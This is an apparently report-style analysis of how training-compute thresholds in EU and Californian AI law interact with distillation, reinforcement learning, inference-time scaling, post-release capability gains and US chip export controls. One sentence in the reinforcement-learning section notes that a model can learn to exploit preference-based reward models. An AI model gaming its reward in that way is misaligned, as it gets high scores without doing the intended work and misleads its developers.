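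Distillation can also save a great deal of computation. Suppose a company's customers use a trillion tokens a day. A teacher with 300 billion active parameters would need about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to generate them, and a student with 30 billion would need a tenth of that. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, the student would save about $750,000 a day, or more than $270 million a year.

The net cost of distillation, S in the decision rule D > V + S, is therefore strongly negative for a company with many customers. It will distil whether or not a threshold exists, as long as customers accept a slightly weaker model. A threshold is more likely to affect whether the company releases the teacher. If a release would bring an audit or a delay, the company has an added reason to keep the teacher for internal use and sell only the student. Its researchers would do much the same work either way, but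 outsiders would learn less about its strongest model if it stayed internal.

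## Reinforcement learning and other post-training

In distillation, a student model mostly learns what its teacher can already do. Reinforcement learning (RL) lets a model improve from its own attempts, so a developer can use it even when no better teacher exists. But the compute used for RL counts as training compute under both the EU and the American rules. RL can keep a strong model below a threshold only while it uses little compute or adds more capability per operation than pre-training would.

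### How a model learns from graded attempts

RL works best on tasks whose answers a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* describes R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek made by applying RL directly to DeepSeek-V3's pre-trained base. At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. A program graded all 512 attempts, comparing final maths answers with the known ones and running code on test cases.

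The training method then compared each attempt with the others at the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, with limits on how much any one step can change the model. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about solving that question. RL therefore needs a base model that sometimes gets hard questions right.

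DeepSeek ran 10,400 reinforcement learning steps, which produced about 5.3 million attempts at problems. It gave the model no examples of good reasoning, but the attempts grew longer during training and included more checking and more alternative approaches.

Many tasks, such as writing, have no reliable automatic grader. DeepSeek trained separate reward models for general helpfulness and safety, but used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps of R1's training because a model can learn to exploit them.

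R1-Zero's output also mixed languages and was hard to read. To make R1, DeepSeek added fine-tuning on worked examples and further RL. This raised the AIME maths score only from 77.9% to 79.8%, but the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction-following, rose from 24.7% to 87.6%. As with the distilled models, the fine-tuning would have taken less than a thousandth of the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3.

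### Where the compute goes

Generating the attempts takes much of the chip time in RL, but not necessarily most of the FLOP. Generating a token takes two FLOP per active parameter and training on it takes six, figures that *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) also uses. At those rates, generation accounts for a quarter of the FLOP if a developer trains on every attempt, as DeepSeek did, and for more than half only if the developer trains on fewer than a third of the attempts.

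In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) measured the share of compute used for updates in small models of up to 7 billion parameters. With rule-based graders, updates used about 72% of the compute in the best runs. The share fell to about 44% when a separate model graded the reasoning, partly because running the grader also used some of the compute. The experiments made only two attempts per question and adjusted only a small set of added parameters, so the share at a large developer could be quite different.

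RL takes more chip time per FLOP than pre-training because the model has to write its own attempts. Chips can process all the tokens of a finished attempt together when the model learns from it, but they have to generate those tokens in order and reread the parameters from memory each time, which leaves much of their arithmetic capacity idle. DeepSeek reports about 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero's RL, or 4% of the hours it used to pre-train V3. If the attempts averaged 8,000 tokens, the RL took about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.4% of the pre-training total. An outsider who estimated the RL's FLOP from chip hours, assuming the same utilisation as in pre-training, would then overstate it about tenfold.

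### What the first runs bought

Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero cost about $202,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, and raised the model's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%. Spending the same amount on additional pre-training would have increased the pre-training budget by about 4% and hardly changed the score.

Epoch AI also uses R1-Zero as an example of gains from little compute, but it estimates that the model's RL used one-fifth of the base model's pre-training compute, or about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP. That looks too high, because chips with the H100's peak 16-bit speed could perform at most 3.6 × 10^23 operations in 101,000 chip-hours. A lower figure would strengthen Epoch AI's point, because the same gain would have taken less compute.

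OpenAI's early reasoning models followed the same pattern. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI built o1-high on GPT-4o and used less than 10% as much compute for the reasoning training as for pre-training. In Epoch AI's comparison, o1-high scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, up from 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, up from 50%.

These gains came partly from RL and partly from the new models reasoning for much longer before answering. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* separates the two effects for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 and its reasoning successor, Sonnet 3.7. With answers of the same length, RL gave a noticeable but fairly small improvement. Most of the gain came from reasoning for about 30 times longer. RL made this extra reasoning useful, since the base model couldn't have used it as well, but the developer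 or customer pays for it with every answer.

### Fast growth from a small base

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training had grown about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, RL compute would grow from 1% to 100% of pre-training compute in six to ten months.

Public evidence suggests that developers have sharply increased the compute they use for RL. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and Ord reports that o3, released in April 2025, used about ten times as much RL. He infers another tenfold increase for GPT-5 from its performance, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed it. In July 2025 xAI showed a chart suggesting that it had used about as much compute for Grok 4's RL as for its pre-training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, estimates that Grok 4's post-training used about 10^26 FLOP.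 If xAI's chart measured chip time, the FLOP figure could be much lower.

Ord argues that returns to RL compute fall sharply at this scale. OpenAI's charts show o1's AIME score rising from about 33% to 66% as RL compute grew a hundredfold. Across o1 and o3, a 10,000-fold increase took the score from about 26% to 88%. Letting a model reason for longer achieves a similar gain with only a hundredfold increase in inference compute. Ord estimates that matching one step in the GPT series, such as from GPT-3 to GPT-4, would take a million times more RL compute, compared with a hundred times more pre-training compute.

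The million-fold estimate is the weakest part of his case because it combines several rough conversion rates. The AIME results are firmer, but they come from one company's charts for one competition, and test scores can't rise above 100%. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) models RL gains as an S-curve that starts slowly, steepens and then levels off. Developers could shift the curve by finding better RL methods.

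Ord's argument about how much compute RL scaling requires holds even if the exchange rates are wrong. When RL uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, ten times more RL raises the total by only 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Developers got their early gains with little additional compute because they started from so little RL, and they can't repeat this once RL is a large share of the total.

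### Whether post-training escapes the threshold

The table adds RL to a model pre-trained with a fixed 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU's threshold. The fourth column leaves out the generation of attempts, which the Commission doesn't name in its guidelines, and assumes the developer trains on every attempt.

| RL share of total | RL compute (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Total without generating attempts (FLOP) | Growth in total if RL increases tenfold |
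|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 × 10^24 | 5.05 × 10^24 | 5.04 × 10^24 | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 0.56 × 10^24 | 5.56 × 10^24 | 5.42 × 10^24 | 1.9 times |
| 25% | 1.67 × 10^24 | 6.67 × 10^24 | 6.25 × 10^24 | 3.25 times |
| 50% | 5.00 × 10^24 | 1.00 × 10^25 | 8.75 × 10^24 | 5.5 times |

When RL makes up 1% of training compute, it can transform the model's reasoning while barely changing the total. Adding enough RL to bring the model to the EU's threshold would raise that share to 50%. This takes a hundred times as much RL, which on Ord's reading of the o1 chart would raise the model's AIME score from about 33% to 66%. To reach California's threshold of 10^26, RL would have to make up 95% of the total.

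The claim that post-training escapes thresholds was therefore fair in 2024, but it became less true as developers used more RL. If Ord's estimate for Grok 4 is right, the model's post-training alone used about as much compute as the American threshold. It is unclear whether attempts count toward the total, and this matters more as RL grows. Leaving them out changes the total by almost nothing in the first row but by an eighth in the last, which is enough to keep that model below the threshold. A company applying RL to someone else's model has more leeway, because under the Commission's one-third rule it usually becomes a provider only when RL exceeds a quarter of the combined total.

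A developer could also keep the total at 5 × 10^24 operations but move compute from pre-training to RL, which might make the model much stronger. Epoch AI bases its main objection to fixed thresholds on this. When legislators drafted the EU AI Act, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute, so the total was a reasonable guide to capability. But the total counts pre-training and RL operations equally, and early RL added far more capability per operation, so models with the same total can differ widely in ability.

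Legislators could respond to ordinary efficiency gains by periodically lowering the threshold. Epoch AI doubts that this would be enough when the mix of compute changes, because nobody knows how to weigh one kind of compute against another, and the value of RL depends on the model it starts from. Ord's evidence suggests that total compute can also overstate what a model can do, as it would if RL made up half of the total and most of that RL brought little improvement. Ord says that Grok 4's performance doesn't seem to have improved significantly despite its heavy post-training, although he calls this evidence inconclusive.

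Developers had ample commercial reason to adopt RL when a few hundred thousand dollars could buy a gain like R1-Zero's, but a threshold may still affect how much RL they use. On the assumptions above, each of R1-Zero's RL operations took about ten times as much chip time as a pre-training operation. That makes RL more expensive per operation, but a legal limit on FLOP counts only the number of operations. A company trying to stay under the limit might therefore use more RL than the market alone would justify.

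### How much RL is worth doing

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how to divide a fixed compute budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning (RL). They used chess because they could control all the training data and check every move. They pre-trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning, and then applied RL to chess puzzles. With small budgets, more pre-training worked better. As budgets grew, the best share for RL rose, from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million.

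Better pre-training also made RL more effective. Models with lower error in predicting human moves scored higher after the same amount of RL, and models that had seen more games improved faster. RL greatly increased the chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt. In the larger models, however, it hardly changed the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed, and more pre-training often raised that chance more than RL did. RL sometimes led models to correct moves they had almost never chosen before, mostly on hard puzzles, but it also reinforced some wrong moves.

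These models used at most about 10^21 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold, so the exact shares may not apply to large language models. When Shen and colleagues trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on maths, they again found that longer pre-training made RL more effective. A theoretical study, *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), likewise gives pre-training the largest share of the budget. In its model, the best share for RL first rises and then falls as the budget grows.

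Taken together, the 2026 work favours Ord's view that developers can't keep replacing pre-training with RL, but it doesn't support his million-fold figure. RL is still worth a substantial minority of the budget, and it gives the largest gains on a strong base model. Pachocki reported that OpenAI's text-prediction error fell in 2026, which also suggests that better pre-training still mattered at the frontier. A developer that cut pre-training to stay below a threshold would therefore weaken the RL meant to compensate for the cut.

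Forecasts of results at higher compute than existing runs remain unreliable. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that simple trend lines predict maths results well up to twice the compute used to fit them, but do worse on coding and planning. Developers designing a training run around a legal limit may need to forecast results at much more than twice the compute of their existing runs.

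### When a model's reasoning trains its successor

RL also produces text that developers can reuse as training data. The first examples that DeepSeek used to train R1 contained reasoning that R1-Zero had written and that people and another model had then made more readable. DeepSeek used the same 600,000 reasoning examples to train its distilled models and to fine-tune R1 in a later round. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 partly on data from many runs of o1.

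*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, Forethought, 2025) describes how a developer could improve language models by repeating two steps many times. A model first reasons at length to reach better answers than it could give quickly. The developer then trains a successor to give those answers with less reasoning. The successor reasons at length in turn, and the developer uses its answers to train the next model.

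Ord's precedent is AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from Google's AI company DeepMind. It started with random play and searched through possible moves to improve its choices. Every 25,000 games, DeepMind trained the model to predict what the search would choose, then repeated the process with the improved model. After 40 days it played at a professional level even without the search. But Go has a clear winner, and Ord doubts that the method will work as well where answers are hard to check. He wrote in October 2025 that no developer had yet visibly made it work for language models.

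Which model the compute counts toward depends on whether the developer keeps training one model or starts a new one. Suppose a model begins with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and each round of post-training adds 10^24 FLOP. In the EU, every round counts toward the same model, so the total reaches the 10^25 threshold after five rounds.

Now suppose the developer pre-trains a new model each time, using 5 × 10^24 FLOP, plus 0.5 × 10^24 for each model after the first to generate private synthetic data with the previous model. By the fifth model, it has used 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. But the fifth model's own total is only 5.5 × 10^24 in the EU, where the earlier models' training doesn't count, and could be 5 × 10^24 in California if generating the synthetic data doesn't count either.

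The second route costs far more because the developer pays for pre-training every time, and few companies would choose it only to avoid a threshold. A company that already plans a new model every few months could follow it at little extra cost. A model in the chain could also cross the EU's threshold and stay internal, as an unreleased teacher model could. Ord warns that a company could go through several rounds before outsiders learned how capable its models had become.

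## Computation at the time of use and gains after assessment

The EU and American compute totals include reinforcement learning but not the computation a finished model uses to answer. A developer or customer can therefore get better answers from a model by using more computation on each one, without adding to the model's counted total.

### Ways to spend more on an answer

The simplest way to use more computation when a model answers a question is to let it reason for longer. The model can also reread a finished answer, look for mistakes and write a better version.

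Another way is to have the model make many attempts and then select one. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. The user still has to find the right answer among the 50. Automated tests can check each attempt at code, and proof-checking software can check formal mathematics. Without a checker, the user can take the most common answer, which works only if the right answer comes up more often than any particular wrong one.

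Search selects among steps instead of whole answers. The system tries several next steps, estimates which are promising and continues from those, as AlphaGo Zero did with moves in Go. An agent repeatedly takes an action with a tool such as a web browser or code interpreter, reads the result and decides what to do next, often using millions of tokens on one task.

### The exchange rate between training and use

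*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimated how much extra computation per answer can make up for a smaller training run. This trade-off depends mainly on the task.

| Kind of task | Reduction in training compute | Increase in compute per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks, except those needing specific facts or narrow skills | About 10 times | 10 to 100 times |
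| Tasks that need step-by-step reasoning or divide into easier parts | About 100 times | 100 to 1,000 times |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 100,000 to 1 million times |

They had seen the last rate only in coding and formal mathematics. Each method also stops working at some point. In the board game Hex, a program that searched about 40 times as many positions could match one trained with ten times the compute, but this trade between search and training disappeared as play became nearly perfect. Combining methods helps less than the sum of their separate gains, because they often fix the same weaknesses. Villalobos and Atkinson put the practical limit for combinations at a 100- to 1,000-fold saving in training compute. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* likewise puts the limit of the trade at a few orders of magnitude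 in most cases.

Snell and colleagues (2024) compared the two uses of compute in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*. With total computation held equal, a small model that used more computation on each answer could outperform one 14 times larger on problems that the small model already solved some of the time. The best method for using the extra compute varied with the difficulty of the problem. Choosing the method to suit each problem made the extra compute more than four times as effective as picking the best of many attempts.

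Reinforcement learning later made longer reasoning more useful. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) write in *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* that reasoning models didn't appear earlier partly because extra inference did little for the models of the time. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) cites an estimate that an ordinary model would need ten times the training compute to match a reasoning model on some maths and science tests.

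Ruiloba Portilla also measured the exchange rate on public test results. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. The article reports a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but these two figures differ only 14-fold. The difference in computation is probably smaller still, because a model with less training usually has fewer parameters and so uses less compute per token. If the weaker models had a third as many active parameters as the stronger ones, they would need about five times the computation to match them. That is a better rate than Villalobos and Atkinson expected for most language tasks, but it comes from a single test and relies on estimates of training compute.

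### What the trade costs

Suppose a developer could train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the EU's threshold. The model would have 100 billion active parameters and use 10^15 FLOP to write each 5,000-token answer. Instead, the developer trains a smaller model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the threshold, and spends 30 times as much computation on each answer to reach the same quality.

At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, the smaller run saves about $63 million. But each answer then costs 4.2 cents instead of 0.14 cents, which cancels out the savings after about 1.6 billion answers.

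| Answers per day | Extra cost of answers in a year | Net cost after the saving on training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $15 million | −$48 million |
| 10 million | $149 million | $85 million |
| 100 million | $1.5 billion | $1.4 billion |

The last column is S in the decision rule D > V + S. A company with few customers would save money by training the smaller model, so it wouldn't need a legal reason to do so. A company that serves 100 million answers a day would lose far more by training the smaller model than the EU's duties are likely to cost it. A threshold could change the decision only for companies in between, near the point where the two costs balance.

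How long the savings last depends heavily on how much computation per answer it takes to match the larger model. If it took only five times as much, the savings would last for about 11 billion answers. However, generating text usually uses less than 40% of the hardware's computing capacity, so each answer takes more hardware time and the savings run out sooner.

### How far experiments have pushed it

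Goemans and colleagues cite Alibaba's four-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 as a small model that performed on a par with o3-mini (high), an OpenAI reasoning model. A developer would have to train a model of that size on more than 400 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold, about 28 times as many as DeepSeek used to pre-train V3.

The result comes from *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2025). The model first makes 16 attempts at a problem. It then receives four of them, chosen at random, and writes an improved solution. It does this 16 times with different sets of four to produce a new group of 16 solutions, and the process repeats for ten steps. A wrong attempt can still help, because some of its intermediate steps may be right. The researchers picked the final answer at random from the last group,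 without using an outside checker.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved. HMMT is a maths competition like AIME, and SuperGPQA tests graduate-level knowledge. Majority voting used the same number of attempts as the full method.

| Test | Single attempt | Majority vote | Recursive self-aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 43.9 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| HMMT 2025 | 27.2 | 35.0 | 47.6 |
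| LiveCodeBench v6 | 49.6 | Not tested | 56.7 |
| SuperGPQA | 41.9 | 48.2 | 47.4 |

The method uses about 160 solutions per problem, and most of them also require the model to read four earlier ones. It raised the AIME score by 29 points but the coding score by only seven. The comparison with o3-mini also favours the small model, since o3-mini didn't use the method. The model's own ability also limited the gains. As the steps continued, the success rate approached but didn't exceed the share of problems that at least one solution in the group had got right.

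RL doesn't automatically make a model better at this. When Venkatraman and colleagues applied their method to a model trained with ordinary RL, it did worse than the version without RL on four of five tests. RL that included practice in combining solutions improved results on four of the five.

Agents can use much larger token budgets. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *More compute, more capability* (2026) that raising frontier models' token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved their performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. For cyber tasks, AISI estimated the length of task a model could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For one recent model, this length rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million.

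Each further gain takes more computation as the budget grows. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports a similar pattern for four agent systems on four benchmarks. All four systems kept improving as the budget rose from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but past a certain point, dividing the same budget among several separate sessions produced larger gains than using it all in one longer session.

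Some tasks hardly benefit from extra compute at the time of use. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored an average of 1.0 point lower at a higher reasoning setting, a difference within the range of chance. Combining three runs by vote changed the score by half a point and used three times as many tokens. AISI also found that every model stopped improving within its usual budget on HealthBench, a medical test. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that scores can also stay flat because a test's rules give the model no way to use the extra budget.

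### Ord's argument against training thresholds

Toby Ord used a rule of thumb in his Forethought essay of February 2025 to compare the two kinds of scaling:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times as much inference gains the equivalent of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude of training compute. It would perform like a model trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. Its training compute would be a tenth of the EU's threshold, but it would perform like models well above the American threshold.

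Ord expected the problem to appear first in a few important tasks, because someone could use vastly more inference compute on those and the ordinary amount on the rest. He acknowledged that many current methods seem to plateau however much inference is added, but noted that OpenAI's o3 had already used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model, and was still improving. In February he wrote that inference scaling threatened to break the whole approach. By October he had softened this, writing only that it "complicates" the use of thresholds and that the most capable models would probably still need a lot of training compute.

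Ruiloba Portilla's data support the milder version. Scores levelled off in every period of model releases, and models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. Ruiloba Portilla also compared two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day, one trained with nine times the compute of the other. The larger model scored higher throughout. It also gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a scientific programming test, though the smaller model gained at least as much as the larger on some easier tests. A small model with a large token budget may therefore fall furthest behind on the hardest tasks. But the data cover only single runs, so they don't show the effect of the repeated sampling that gave Villalobos and Atkinson their largest savings.

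DeepSeek-R1 partly fits Ord's description. In *The Inference Gap*, a poster for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, Caparelli Piochi puts its training compute at about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP and notes that it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. But some of R1's performance came from reinforcement learning, which counts as training, and OpenAI hasn't published o1's training compute. The comparison therefore can't show how much training the longer reasoning replaced.

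Training-compute thresholds do not cover this kind of substitution. Ansari found that the EU Act and the revoked federal order attach no duty to inference, and the same is true of the UK's voluntary code of practice. A model below the threshold therefore stays below it however much compute people use to run it.

### A cost that recurs with every question

The main reply to Ord is that a developer pays for training once but for inference with every answer, so keeping training small to avoid a law adds a continuing expense. Villalobos and Atkinson expected companies with many customers to spend more on training instead, to make each answer cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla finds that they do. Models have been shrinking by about 42% a year relative to the size that would minimise training compute, while training data has grown. This pushes companies towards the threshold, since a small model needs extra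 training to match a larger one.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the burden may not last, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one broad index of tests falls by a median factor of 73 a year, though individual estimates vary enormously. Much of this decline comes from newer and smaller models, so the cost of running any particular model falls more slowly.

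The economic reply is convincing for mass-market products but hardly applies to someone who needs only a few answers. In the example above, 10,000 answers from the smaller model would cost about $420. Even Ord's 10,000-fold increase would be affordable on that scale. If a model with 20 billion active parameters normally wrote 5,000 tokens, one answer with 10,000 times the compute would cost about $2.80. The limit for such a user is how well the model can use the compute, which depends on the task.

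### What a model can gain after its assessment

Larger inference budgets also complicate the assessment of models above the threshold. A developer tests a model before release with particular tools and a particular token limit, but users may later have more tools and a higher limit. Goemans and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, call the resulting improvements "non-model gains". They divide these into gains from more inference, better systems around the model, and assets the developer never had, such as classified data.

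AISI's tests show that a low token limit can greatly understate what a model can do. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could complete from roughly two hours to 14. In one simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model could succeed with fewer than 30 million tokens. In a related experiment, AISI used up to 100 million tokens and expected performance to keep rising beyond that. A run with 50 million tokens cost only about $10 on average, so an attacker could easily afford a larger budget than many evaluations allow.

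Such gaps have grown recently. AISI found that, until November 2025, raising the token limit rarely changed the results, because models lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes. Newer models gain more from the same increase. A token limit that was adequate for testing one generation may therefore lead testers to underestimate the next.

Outsiders can also find better ways to use a model after its release. Venkatraman and colleagues applied their method to Google's Gemini 3 Flash through its public interface, without access to its parameters. The model's score on the public version of ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, rose from 37.8% to 59.3%. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored lower and cost about ten times as much. Google could have tested Gemini 3 Flash carefully before release and still missed this gain, because other researchers developed the method.

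Evidence for gains from tools is less exact. Goemans and colleagues point to Big Sleep, a Google system that gave a language model a code browser and a debugger. It was the first such agent to discover a previously unknown security flaw. They also cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in pre-training would. These are selected successes, and Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that most systems built on frontier models don't meaningfully extend what the models can do.

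### What triggers a new assessment

The EU's code of practice covers many of these changes. A company that signs the safety and security chapter must update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The code's examples include material changes in the model's capabilities through further post-training, new tools or more inference compute. They also include serious incidents, better evaluation methods and material changes in how the model is used. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must complete a full risk assessment before putting the changed model on the EU market. It must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

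Ansari's finding therefore needs qualifying. More inference doesn't add to a model's counted compute, but, as Ord notes, the EU's AI Office can also designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities. Once a model falls under the systemic-risk rules, whether because of its counted compute or by designation, a company that has signed the code must take inference into account. The company still makes the first decision about whether a change is material.

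California has a looser test. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough. Smaller developers don't have to publish a framework, so they needn't disclose any criterion.

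Suppose a large developer tests a model with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Three months after release, it raises the limit for customers to 50 million and adds a tool for running code, without changing the model's parameters. Under the EU code, the developer would have to reassess the model before making these changes if they would materially increase its capabilities, and AISI's results suggest they could. In California, the developer could argue that it had modified the service but not the model. Further RL would be easier to class as a modification of the model, but the developer's own criteria would still determine whether the modification was substantial.

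A customer that makes the same changes is unlikely to take on a provider's duties, because the Commission's one-third rule concerns only training compute, and adding a tool or raising the token budget involves no training. The original provider has to notice the change through its monitoring, which is difficult if the model is open-weight and runs on the customer's own chips.

Neither trigger normally applies to a model that started below the threshold. The smaller model in the cost example, trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, could match one trained with ten times as much compute. Its developer would still have no systemic-risk assessment to update unless the EU had designated the model because of its capabilities.

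## Chip export controls as a comparison

A training-compute threshold adds duties for developers but lets them use as much computation as they can afford. US export controls on AI chips go further, because they limit which chips Chinese developers can buy. If compute rules redirect research, the effect should be easiest to find under these controls. The controls also put pressure on chip designers, who lose sales in a large market if a product exceeds the technical limits.

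### Chips built to fit under the limits

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of advanced chips to China, aiming to keep the chips out of weapons design, military modernisation and surveillance (BIS, 2022).

Under the rule, exporters needed a licence only for chips that reached both of two limits, and BIS would normally refuse one for China. The first limit was a transfer rate to other chips of 600 gigabytes per second (ArentFox Schiff, *Summary of ECCN Changes*, 2022). The second was a processing score of 4,800. This score, now called total processing performance (TPP), is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's A100 scores about 5,000 and its H100 about 15,800.

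Nvidia slowed the connections between its chips but kept their processing speed. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the H800 exchanges data with other chips in the same server at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with the H100's 900. The H800 is also slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters little for AI training. The A800 was the corresponding version of the A100. According to Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023), Nvidia and Intel released such cut-down chips within months of the first rule.

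BIS thought these chips could still provide training capability nearly comparable to that of the chips it had restricted, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In October 2023 it therefore dropped the connection-speed test and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Lowering the TPP limit alone would have caught gaming chips and discontinued models that BIS didn't want to control. The density measure separates newer designs from older ones and stops buyers from getting round the rule with many smaller chips, as Export Compliance Daily reports.

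The table gives CSET's account of the 2023 limits for data-centre chips.

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement for sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, which BIS normally refuses |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, which BIS normally refuses |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Expedited licence |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Expedited licence |
| Any other combination | Any other combination | No licence under this rule |

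Under the October 2023 revision, a chip could avoid licensing only if its total processing performance (TPP) was below 2,400, about 15% of the H100's, unless its performance density was very low. Rhodium Group read the revision as a warning to chip designers not to make high-performance products for China, because later rules would cover those too. Nvidia still made one, the H20. The Fab visualizations' *The October 2023 Reload* describes a repeating pattern in which new rules followed each workaround every six to twelve months.

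In the decision rule D > V + S, Nvidia's D was the profit on every restricted chip it could otherwise have sold in China. V was only the discount buyers would want for slower connections, and S was the cost of modifying an existing design, so Nvidia had a strong reason to build products just under the limits. Nvidia redirected its product design, but the H800 needed little new research. The measure turned out to be easy to satisfy, and BIS replaced it in only a year.

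### How DeepSeek trained on the H800

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, and it used four main methods to get more from them.

The first is a mixture of experts. Each expert layer in V3 contains 256 specialised parts, and the model sends each token to eight of them and to one more that all tokens share.

The second method, multi-head latent attention, reduces the memory a model needs while writing text. Models normally store intermediate results for every earlier token so that they don't have to compute them again. DeepSeek's method stores a compressed version of these results. In a conversation of 100,000 tokens, V3 needs about 7 gigabytes for them, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs about 52, well over half of an H800's memory.

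DeepSeek also did most of the heavy arithmetic in an 8-bit format. Small numbers can lose detail when they share a scale with a few very large ones, so DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups. It kept higher precision for sensitive steps, including attention. In tests on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit numbers.

The fourth method deals with the data traffic that sparse experts create between chips. A token's experts may be on chips in several servers, and DeepSeek found that moving the data would take about as long as the calculations. Its scheduling method, DualPipe, has the chips calculate for one batch while they exchange data for another. If the two overlapped perfectly, each training step would take about half as long. DeepSeek also restricted each token to experts on at most four servers. The token's data crosses the slow network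 between servers once for each server, then travels to the right chips over faster connections inside it. Even so, up to 20 of each chip's 132 processing units handled communication rather than the model's calculations.

The table compares the savings that DeepSeek's papers report with their effect on a legal compute total.

| Method | Saving | Effect on counted training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse experts | 250 billion operations per token, against 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B | Lowers it |
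| Compressed attention memory | 70 kilobytes per token, against 516 for Llama 3.1 405B | Little or none |
| 8-bit training | Half the memory of 16-bit numbers and, in theory, twice the speed | None |
| Communication scheduling | Most of the time chips would spend waiting for data | None |

Only the sparse experts would do much to keep a model under a training-compute threshold. The comparison with Llama also overstates the gain, because Llama 3.1 405B was an unusually large dense model. Compared with Alibaba's dense 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, V3 saved a little over a third of the operations per token.

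### How much the controls explain

DeepSeek's engineers connect some of this work directly to the controls. Zhao and colleagues write that Nvidia cut the H800's connection speed to comply with regulations, and that they designed the routing limits to suit that hardware. Their network could have connected 16,384 chips, but they installed only a little over 2,000 because of what they call "policy and regulatory constraints".

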